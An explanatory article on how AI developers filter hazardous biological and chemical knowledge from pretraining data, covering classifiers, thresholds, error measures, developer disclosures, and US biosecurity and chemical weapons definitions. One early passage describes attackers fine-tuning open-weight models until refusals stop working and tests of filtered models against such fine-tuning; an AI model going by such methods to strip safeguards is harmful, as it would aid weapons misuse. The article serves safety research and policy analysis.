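# How small sets of labelled examples define hazardous knowledge in AI training data

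## How training data is filtered for hazardous content

Pretraining data filtering means removing selected text from a language model's training corpus before training begins. The corpus is a very large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and the model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in it. Developers measure the corpus in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most filtering has ordinary purposes, such as discarding duplicates and spam. Some developers also filter out hazardous knowledge, chiefly knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Technical reports often classify this knowledge as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

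A training corpus is too large for people to read in full, so developers write or borrow a definition of hazardous content and gather a small set of labelled documents, called the seed set. They use the seed set to train a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories, and then run it on the rest of the corpus. Much of that text is dual-use, meaning that it is useful in medicine or industry but also to anyone planning serious harm.

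### Removing knowledge and teaching refusal

Refusal training is a more familiar safeguard than data filtering. Developers apply it after a model has learned from its corpus, so the model learns to decline certain requests but may still hold the knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes using both methods on the same pair of models. These are open-weight models, so anyone can download and change their numerical parameters, or weights. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune such models (train them a little further on chosen examples) until the refusals stop working. The company cannot revoke access once the weights are public.

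Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models for proxy knowledge, which is close to what an attacker would need but was judged by experts to be safe enough to publish. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what competing methods withstood. However, they used the information well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so a model with a search tool can still use hazardous knowledge that was filtered from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small number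 of documents, but less well for general tendencies such as abusive language, where other groups had mixed results.

A third safeguard is a classifier that screens people's conversations with a finished model. It is built similarly to a pretraining filter but is much easier to correct. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes rewriting such a classifier's rules over several weeks, producing new training examples from them and retraining it to let more harmless biology through. By the time a developer finds the same fault in a pretraining filter, they may already have trained a model on the wrongly filtered data.

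### One document's path through a filter

A hypothetical review article describes how manufacturers grow influenza virus to make vaccines. It contains nothing secret, but a cautious reader might hesitate over it because it discusses handling a pathogen in large quantities.

The developer first needs a definition, perhaps "text that would substantially help someone produce a biological weapon". Whether the vaccine article meets it depends on how one reads "substantially". Annotators then apply the definition to the documents in the seed set. They may be biologists, paid workers without a scientific background, or a language model. The vaccine article is almost certainly not in the seed set, but a similar document may be, and its label will strongly affect how the article is classified.

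Next the developer trains the classifier on the labelled documents. In OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company points out that a traditional classifier never sees the written policy. It infers the policy from whatever the documents labelled unsafe have in common and whatever sets them apart from the rest. The definition thus reaches the classifier only through the labels. If the annotators read "substantially" more strictly than its author intended, their reading is the one that carries forward. (A large language model can instead work from a written policy in its prompt, though at a far higher cost per document.)

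Suppose the classifier gives the vaccine article a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether the article is removed depends on the threshold the developer picks. A threshold of 0.5 would remove it, while 0.9 would keep it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that scored every document, removed those above a threshold, and varied the threshold to trade safety against usefulness. The paper highlighted a threshold of 0.939. Aggressive filtering did the most harm to ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect if articles like the vaccine one score near the threshold.

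If a filter removes an article, other text usually takes its place. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool so that it would contain as many examples as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues trained on part of their filtered corpus a second time to reach the same number of training tokens.

In practice, pipelines often begin with a step that takes less computation than the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues first checked each document against a blocklist of terms associated with the hazardous category. In the two-stage version of their filter, only documents with two or more of those terms went on to the classifier, which kept the computation for filtering below one percent of that used for training. In the Anthropic experiment, the most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues built relied on a model that took too much computation to run over a whole corpus,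 so they scanned it with a much smaller one. Whether a document is removed can therefore depend on the computation available as well as on how hazardous content is defined.

### Measuring a filter's errors

A filter can err by removing a harmless document (a false positive) or keeping a hazardous one (a false negative). The invented counts below are for a filter run on one million documents.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
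|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 7,200 | 990,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 991,000 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are hazardous, here 2,000 in a million, or 0.2 percent. The flag rate is the share of all documents that the filter marks for removal, here 9,000 in a million, or 0.9 percent. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 1,800 of 9,000, or 20 percent, so four out of five removed documents are harmless.

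Lowering the threshold can only add to the removed column. Recall rises or stays level, false positives accumulate, and precision usually falls. Researchers often combine the two measures in the F1 score, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table this gives 2 × 0.20 × 0.90 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.33.

Precision and F1 both depend heavily on prevalence. Suppose a developer tests the same filter on 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents. It still removes 90 percent of the hazardous documents (900) and about 0.7 percent of the harmless ones (7), but precision is now 99 percent and F1 is 0.94. Hazardous text is much rarer in a corpus than in a test set, so precision and F1 measured on a test set are a poor guide to how the filter will perform on the corpus unless the developer also reports the prevalence.

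F1 scores can also mislead when the test documents are synthetic. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing their classifiers, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. On this synthetic set, the large classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 and the small one 0.94. But when they filtered training data with the small classifier and then the large one, the resulting models scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and they add that harm may be hard to specify in a prompt.

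All these measures also assume that someone knows which row of the table each document belongs in, which depends on how hazardous content is defined. Under a stricter definition, the vaccine article would move from the harmless row to the hazardous one. Flagging it would then count as a true positive instead of a false positive, and the filter's precision would rise.

### The sizes involved

Published seed sets range from a few thousand documents to about 200,000; the one used for *Deep Ignorance* had 198,184. O'Brien and colleagues put modern pretraining datasets at hundreds of millions of documents or more, so even a large seed set has only one labelled document for every thousand or more that no annotator will see. They trained their own models on 550 billion tokens, which is a lot for a published experiment but far less than commercial developers use. Google trained the largest model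 described in *Gemma 2* (2024) on 13 trillion tokens, and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 23.8 trillion.

The largest developers now publish only a range for the size of their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, on a form with fixed size bands. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both give the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. The experiments with detailed error measurements therefore used datasets at least an order of magnitude smaller than the corpora where the filters matter most.

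### What developers disclose about their own filters

In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues reviewed frontier developers' public statements about filtering, citing Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None of the developers had said precisely what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they filtered, or how they judged the result. These four points are a reasonable test for later documents.

OpenAI has been the most specific about what it removes. For gpt-oss, it filtered harmful content "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing the CBRN filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o, but it did not define which biosecurity knowledge counts as hazardous. Google's reports on Gemma, its family of open-weight models, are vaguer. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report*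 (2026) has a one-sentence paragraph on filtering, which lists reducing "unwanted or unsafe utterances" as one of several aims. Google's safety policies for the model cover hate speech, sexual content and harassment as well as instructions for dangerous activities, and the report does not make clear whether weapons-related biology had its own filter. "Harmful" has long had a broad meaning in this literature. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, sorted their filtering methods into eight strategies, and its search terms included "toxic", "bias", "hate" and "stereotype".

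Developers say little about their filtering methods beyond the types of tool they use. For the first *Gemma* (2024) models, Google used heuristics (hand-written rules) and model-based classifiers. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported using safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful content. A year later, the section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "deduplication and classification" among several filtering methods, and Anthropic repeats the phrase for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Classification" could mean sorting by hazard, quality or language.

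Developers rarely disclose how much data they filter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a companion study to the gpt-oss release, reports that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling reduces how much of a dataset goes into training, but does not by itself separate the hazardous documents from the harmless ones.

None of these passages reports the filters' precision or recall, or an audit of them. The closest evidence on whether the filters work is an experiment by Chen and colleagues. At their chosen threshold, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Blind guessing would score 25 percent, so the model lost a third of its margin over guessing, which they describe as a 33 percent reduction. The work is careful, but it used an experimental model,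 and they do not state that Anthropic filters the training data for its released models in the same way.

The European summaries reveal little about filtering for hazardous knowledge. The form includes a question about the removal of illegal content. OpenAI answered that its measures may include keyword rules, matching against the digital fingerprints of known files, and classifiers; Anthropic listed "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". The question does not cover published virology papers, which are legal. Developers could describe a filter for weapons knowledge in an optional field for other information about data processing, but both companies entered "not applicable" there.

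The 2025 finding therefore still holds for these newer accounts of training data. Withholding some details may be prudent, since a list of removed documents would show a malicious reader where to find hazardous information, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter removed. But they published their code, models and removal rates, which suggests that a developer could report flag rates and error rates without releasing anything dangerous.

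### Who decides the documents near the line

O'Brien and colleagues, whose project was the most open of these, write that real deployment needs a careful line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and that drawing one usually leaves grey areas. They say they did not take up this problem. Their target was an existing benchmark, WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written to test proxies for hazardous knowledge. The experts chose material that was safe to publish. They did not judge the hundreds of millions of web pages being filtered, but their choices helped determine which pages a model would learn from.

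Filters handle clear cases easily. The vaccine article is harder. Whether it is removed depends on the person who wrote the definition, the annotators who labelled something similar, the classifier that generalised from their labels, and the engineer who set the threshold. Perhaps none of the people involved ever considered the article, and it is unclear which of the four decides, in practice, what counts as hazardous.

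## How biosecurity rules define hazardous research

A developer who needs a definition of hazardous biology can start from existing rules. For more than twenty years, American officials and their scientific advisers have been trying to define which biological experiments are dangerous enough to need special review. They have listed dangerous organisms, listed results that would be worrying in almost any organism, and asked experts what harm they could reasonably expect from the work. Most policies combine these methods. The rules were written for a funder, a university committee or a journal editor to apply to a particular experiment.

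### The seven experiments of concern

The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report often called the Fink report after its committee's chairman, named seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, increase its virulence (capacity to cause disease), help it spread, change which hosts it can infect, help it evade detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such work before anyone did it, or at least before publishing it in full.

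Because these classes describe results, they cover obscure microbes as well as notorious ones. The National Academies committee deliberately left out the rest of biology because the field was changing too quickly for useful prediction, and it expected that the list would have to grow. Within microbiology, the classes are very broad. The committee observed that the great majority of experiments on disease-causing bacteria and viruses are designed to find out what makes them virulent.

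The breadth of the seven classes did little harm as long as falling into one led only to a discussion. The committee insisted on case-by-case judgement and was "adamant" that the classes should not become a category of "sensitive but unclassified" research. It thought vague categories would discourage scientists from defensive work, which it considered a bigger risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous. A training-data filter built on the seven classes would use them in roughly the way the committee opposed, because it would withhold any document that fell into one.

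The government set up the advisory board that the committee had recommended, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board gave a general definition of dual-use research of concern as research that one can reasonably anticipate, on current understanding, will provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) quotes the definition in full. It names no organism or experiment, so whether a project qualifies depends on the judgment of whoever assesses it.

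### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011 the board had to advise on two unpublished papers, one sent to *Science* by Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other sent to *Nature* by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin. Both groups had produced forms of H5N1 avian influenza that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not pass from person to person. The board had no legal power over either journal.

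According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's first recommendation, made unanimously in December 2011, was that the journals should publish the papers only after removing the key information others would need to repeat the experiments. Members thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse.

The World Health Organization held a meeting in February 2012 that favoured full publication, although almost everyone who attended was an influenza researcher, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) point out in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*. By March, Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers and presented further data. The journals would accept redaction only if someone created a way to pass the missing details to health officials who needed them. Imperiale and Casadevall write that board members learned in March that redaction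 would trigger export controls and that selective sharing was not feasible, which in effect left a choice between publishing in full and not publishing. Ken Berns, a board member, similarly explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and that no agency was willing to take it on.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that, in new votes, the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some further revision.

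The majority did not think the revised papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. It expected the papers to be of some benefit to the surveillance of natural outbreaks, and feared that withholding the results would damage international cooperation against pandemics. The six dissenters thought the viruses in Fouchier's paper did spread between ferrets and seemed about as pathogenic as the strain they came from, so they considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance systems could use the findings soon, and thought that too much attention to laboratory mutations might distract from natural ones. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because he had used less virulent strains.

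The reversal between December and March is fairly weak evidence that experts are inconsistent, since the papers, the briefings and the available options had all changed. The 12-to-6 split is better evidence, because all eighteen voters were considering the same manuscript at the same meeting. They disagreed about what it showed and how soon anyone would benefit. They seem to have agreed that the work was still of dual-use concern, since the board as a whole concluded this about both revised papers, but they split over what to do about it. Labelling a document hazardous in a seed set also decides what to do about it, because the classifier learns to remove similar documents.

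### Lists of organisms and their limits

In the same month, the government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012). HHS, the US health department, describes the policy's subject as a "well-defined subset" of the life sciences, consisting of 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. A project was checked against the general definition only if it involved at least one of the 15 agents and toxins and one of the seven categories. This rule was easy to apply, and Epstein notes that it would have covered both ferret studies, since H5N1 was on the list. It did not cover work on unlisted agents or toxins, however alarming the result.

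In 2016 the board proposed a different test for the most dangerous research. Reviewers would ask whether the pathogen an experiment was likely to produce would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, regardless of which organism the researchers started with. Epstein considers this a significant advance and the first definition of this kind of research based on risk rather than a list.

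The new definition's treatment of vaccine production, the subject of the hypothetical article in the previous section, changed repeatedly between 2016 and 2024, although the description of the activity stayed nearly the same. In 2016 the board "generally anticipated" that making vaccines, including the fast-growing strains used for them, would need no extra review, but it did not rule review out. In 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) made vaccine production exempt. In 2023 the board recommended dropping the exemption, on the grounds that a project's purpose should not decide whether anyone checks its risks. The government dropped it in 2024 and listed vaccine production among the kinds of work "typically" out of scope.

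The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) used both approaches. Category 1 kept the 2012 structure but expanded the lists to nine experimental outcomes and a much larger set of organisms, most of them from existing US safety lists. Category 2 covered possible pandemic pathogens and any pathogen that researchers might turn into one.

Both categories depended on what one could "reasonably anticipate", which the 2024 policy defined as an outcome that people with the relevant expertise would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but the definition excludes outcomes they consider possible though highly unlikely. The policy gives no figure, so two virologists could agree that an experiment had a 3 percent chance of producing a more transmissible virus and still classify it differently.

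The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate all the research that might need oversight, and asks scientists to watch for risky work on unlisted organisms. Its examples of the risks behind each outcome include a method for producing large quantities of a pathogen. The vaccine article fits that description rather well. It would still fall outside Category 1 if its strain of influenza were not on the organism list, or if reviewers judged that nobody could readily use the information to cause harm. A developer who used only the outcomes from this test would probably remove the article from the training data.

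### The policy that replaced the 2024 rules

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. In biology, gain of function can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most such changes are harmless, so the word "dangerous" determines which research the suspension covers.

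The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. Its drafters describe it as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), written for a federation of scientific societies, describes it similarly. This slightly overstates the change, because Category 2 already did not rely on a fixed list of organisms.

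The new policy defines research with any biological agent as dangerous gain-of-function research if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The seven outcomes closely resemble the Fink committee's. The government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. Work that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes needs independent review first, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

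| Rule | Organisms covered | Outcomes listed | What experts must judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any microbe | 7 | Whether the benefits outweigh the danger | Review and discussion |
| US policy, 2012 | 15 agents and toxins | 7 | Whether others could directly misapply the results | Risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risk |
| US policy, 2024, Category 1 | Regulated agents and most other high-risk pathogens | 9 | Whether others could misapply the results with little or no modification | Review by the institution and the funder |
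| US policy, 2024, Category 2 | Any pathogen that might gain pandemic potential | 4 | Whether the result would significantly threaten public health, health systems or national security | Further review by the government department |
| US policy, 2026 | Any biological agent | 7 | Whether there is a substantial risk of the outcome and of serious harm to society | No federal funding |

Dropping the lists made the rules depend more on judgement. The 2026 policy defines "has the potential" by reusing the 2024 definition of "reasonably anticipated" word for word. It does not define "substantial risk", although the funding ban depends on that term. It also includes an "information hazard", meaning harm from the spread of information, among the possible consequences for society. An experiment can therefore fall under the ban because of harm from the knowledge it produces, as well as harm from an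 escaped organism.

Purely computational research remains permitted unless it involves a country or institution that the government has listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. Guidance from the funding agencies will largely determine how strictly officials read the definitions. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives a 120-day deadline for that guidance and keeps projects the agency had already flagged on hold until its own requirements are ready.

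### Complaints from both sides

Virologists have long complained that definitions of this kind cover too much research. Some object to "reasonably anticipated" on principle, because researchers who could know an experiment's result in advance would not need to do it. Epstein replies that any rule applied before an experiment must rely on anticipation, and that the only alternative is to anticipate unreasonably. That answers the objection of principle, but not the practical worry that cautious reviewers will delay routine or protective work. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued in 2014 that research on dangerous pathogens is essential and can be safe. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease experts about the new funding ban.

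Officials added a note to the 2024 guidance explaining that infecting specially susceptible laboratory models does not count as changing a pathogen's host range. Without the note, many ordinary experiments would presumably have counted, which gives some support to the worry that the rules could cover routine work.

Biosecurity researchers have the opposite concern, that the rules miss new risks. Epstein identifies two gaps in the 2024 policy. It did not cover making a harmless microorganism dangerous, or building a pandemic pathogen that was not a modification of anything existing. AI design tools might eventually make the second possible. He thought small wording changes would close both gaps. The 2026 policy appears to narrow the second, because it applies to plans to "create or modify" a dangerous agent even if the design came from a computer.

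The older rules also seem to have caught very little. Reviewers considered four projects in seven years under the health department's 2017 framework. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may work for the same institution, but the gap is still large. Epstein's two possible explanations are that the respondents read the definition far too broadly, or that the policy missed most of the research it was meant to catch. Either would be a reason to doubt that a written definition will produce consistent labels.

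People who disagree about whether research is hazardous sometimes use different definitions. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed one of NIH's institutes, insisted that it had not. Epstein explains that Paul meant research that increased the pathogenic properties of a virus, while Fauci meant research that required review under the 2017 rules. NIH had decided that the Wuhan work did not require this review.

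Imperiale and Casadevall call the definition of dual-use research of concern reasonably precise, but say that scientists still cannot agree on what it covers because applying it means judging risks and benefits. They also found the positions of the two camps of 2014 remarkably similar, and some scientists signed both camps' statements. Much of the dispute seems to be about whether it is worse to delay a useful experiment or to allow a dangerous one, which a more exact definition would not settle.

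### Grading data by what a model could learn

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) proposed defining hazards in terms of data rather than experiments. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on some biological data to keep AI from aiding harmful uses such as bioweapons development. Michael Imperiale, a co-author of the paper, had written a decade earlier that experts could not agree on what research was of concern.

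*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield and Berke, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, a name that recalls the biosafety levels of laboratories. Bloomfield and Berke assign specific types of pathogen data to each level according to how much they expect the data to contribute to dangerous capabilities when someone trains an AI model on it, and they match the technical restrictions to the risk. *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (Axios, 2026) reports that the researchers want most biological data to stay open, with protection only for a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse.

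Of all the definitions here, this comes closest to what a training-data filter needs, since it is based on what a model would learn. Its five levels also help, because a reviewer who is unsure about a dataset can put it on a middle level instead of having to label it hazardous or harmless. But someone still has to anticipate the harm, which now depends on AI models that may not exist yet. A type of data that adds little to today's models could matter more to later ones.

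One objection is that the controls might slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked early in the pandemic. Data about a new and dangerous virus is likely to rank high on any scale of risk just when the most people need it. Restricted access can also make existing problems with data worse. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data is already too scattered and incompatible to use well, though Judd also proposes managed access as the remedy. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a plan from the biosecurity organisation NTI | bio, which would instead control access to biological AI tools according to each tool's risk.

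The levels would be hard to transfer directly to a language model's corpus. They sort material such as genetic sequences, protein structures and measurements of biological function, while a language model is trained mostly on prose. Part of Bloomfield and Berke's framework also covers newly created data, which its owners can still control. But most of the text a pretraining filter screens is already on the open web, where, as Axios notes, nobody can recall high-risk data.

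### From a research project to a page of text

American policy has generally left published science unrestricted. In a 1985 directive quoted in a National Academies report, President Reagan declared that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the Fink committee endorsed the principle. The research rules therefore offer little guidance to a developer who applies them to a corpus, because policymakers mostly chose not to regulate published work.

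A textbook page on why some strains of influenza spread more easily than others discusses one of the listed outcomes and may name a listed organism, but it proposes no experiment, so an annotator has no result to anticipate. The annotator could fall back on the general definition and ask whether the page provides knowledge that someone could misapply. The answer depends on whether the annotator judges only what the page adds or the knowledge itself. The page adds almost nothing, because the same knowledge is in many other books, but if the knowledge itself is judged, whole chapters of microbiology might count as hazardous. Reviewers of research rarely face this choice, because a research project is supposed to produce something new.

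A news story about the H5N1 dispute would name a listed organism and a listed outcome, and perhaps mention bioterrorism, without giving any instructions. It could easily contain enough blocklist terms to reach the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter. Whether the classifier flagged it would then depend on how annotators had labelled similar stories.

A forum answer that helps a stranger with a difficult laboratory procedure might be of more practical use to an attacker than the news story, but both kinds of list would miss it if neither person mentioned a pathogen or a dangerous result. An annotator usually has only the text, whereas a committee reviewing a research proposal would know who was doing the work and why.

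Committees also have more choices than annotators. Of the four projects reviewed under the 2017 framework, the health department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of the third and rejected the fourth. Committees also have to consider benefits. Under the 2024 policy, the benefits of research on possible pandemic pathogens had to justify its risks. The benefit of a document in a corpus is whatever a model would learn from it, which is hard to estimate for a single page. An annotator told only to look for hazards doesn't consider benefits, and may well label documents more strictly than the people who wrote the policy would.

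## How chemical weapons rules define a hazardous chemical

The biosecurity rules described so far are American, and most of them govern which research gets approved or funded. Chemical weapons come under an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. A developer who wants to filter out chemical hazards can therefore start from a definition that nearly every government has accepted. But that definition depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, which the developer can seldom tell from a web page.

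### The general purpose criterion and the Schedules

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily disable or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical effect on the body. This definition covers many ordinary substances. Under the general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to produce them) count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

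The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemical are consistent with the permitted purpose. The National Authority CWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian government, describes this requirement as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent. Inspectors can compare a government's stated intention with the chemicals it stores, a check that isn't possible for a document.

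The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. The OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) explains that the Schedules identify which chemicals are subject to the treaty's declarations and inspections, and do not define chemical weapons. One criterion for Schedule 1 is that a chemical has little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, while Schedule 3 allows for large-scale production. The Schedules thus take some account of how much industry needs a chemical, as well as how dangerous it is.

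A chemical can be used as a weapon without being on any Schedule. The standard example is chlorine, which the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes as very widely used in industry and recently used as a weapon. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics and pharmaceuticals. It also includes an ingredient of personal-care products.

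Some entries cover a whole family of chemicals with related structures. Costanzi (2023), a chemist at American University, points out that these entries can include chemicals that nobody has made yet. The 2024 version of the National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* includes 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments had declared by the end of 2023. The family entries also cover compounds that no government has had reason to declare or name.

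### What an annotator can see

Article II covers chemicals, munitions and equipment but not documents, so a developer has to decide separately what makes writing about chemicals hazardous. It is hard to judge a document by whether it would serve a prohibited purpose, because the same page can help both a student and a poisoner.

In practice, annotators have to judge a document by features they can see, such as the name of the chemical, the level of detail or the apparent audience. These features can suggest different labels for the same document, as four invented examples show.

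| Document | Names a scheduled chemical | Gives practical detail | Apparent audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report of a chlorine attack | No | No | General public |
| Safety manual for a plastics plant that uses phosgene | Yes | Yes | Plant workers |
| School textbook chapter on gas in the First World War | Yes | No | Pupils |
| Forum post on harming people with an unscheduled chemical | No | Yes | Anyone interested |

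Only the forum post is plainly meant to help someone cause harm. An annotator who removed documents that name scheduled chemicals would keep the forum post and remove the manual and the textbook chapter. One who judged documents by their level of detail would remove both the forum post and the manual.

Judging by audience works best here, mainly because the examples are easy. A malicious reader can learn from a manual written for plant workers, and a technical report may not show who it was written for. Text extracted from a web page may also have lost the site name and layout that would have helped identify the audience. A developer could tell annotators to combine all three clues, but would still have to say which takes priority when they conflict.

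### The 2019 additions to Schedule 1

The member states changed the Schedules for the first time in 2019. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) records that they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions included Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War and an attacker used in England in 2018 against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent. Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia first objected to a proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, but changed its position after the other states accepted its own proposal to add further chemicals.

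Poisoning someone with a Novichok already counted as using a chemical weapon before the agents were listed. Costanzi Research explains that listing them made them subject to declaration and verification, which are particularly strict for Schedule 1. When the change took effect on 7 June 2020, an unchanged page about one of the new entries would have gone from containing no scheduled chemical to containing a Schedule 1 chemical. If annotators had labelled a seed set by checking names against the Schedules, some of their labels would then have been out of date, although the pages were no more hazardous than before.

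### A toxin on no Schedule

PBS's *Russia poisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny with dart frog toxin* reports that in February 2026 five European governments announced that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from the body of Navalny, who had died in prison. They reported Russia to the OPCW for breaching the Convention.

Russia denied the accusation. According to Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026), its representative at the OPCW also argued that epibatidine was outside the organisation's mandate. The toxin is on no Schedule, but Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that any toxic chemical can fall under the treaty. If Russia's argument rests on the toxin's absence from the Schedules, Article II contradicts it fairly directly, because its definition covers toxic chemicals of any origin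 and uses the Schedules only for verification. Although the toxin is unlisted, Germany's deputy representative told the OPCW's Executive Council in the *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026) that the case revealed a second undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme.

Toxins also belong to both chemistry and biology. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* describes them as toxic chemicals produced by living organisms and counts them as both chemical and biological weapons when used in violation of the Convention. Only two, ricin and saxitoxin, are named on Schedule 1. A developer with separate chemical and biological definitions would need to decide which one applies to a paper on frog toxins. Otherwise, the two sets of annotators might label it differently.

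### Drugs, police and weapons

The treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but governments have disagreed about how far this permission extends. Police may use tear gas against a riot, though the treaty bans its use as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces released an aerosolised fentanyl derivative into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 110 hostages died.

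In the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the member states decided that releasing such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision does not address other permitted uses, so a drug can remain a medicine in an operating theatre even though police may not spray it into a building. Fifty-two states co-sponsored the decision (OPCW, 2021).

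Russia voted against the decision. According to TASS, Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that it did not specify which chemicals it covered. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture and pharmaceuticals. That would be a serious problem for anyone turning the decision into a blocklist, but it is a weaker objection to the decision itself, which restricts one way of using the chemicals and does not affect their use in hospitals or on farms.

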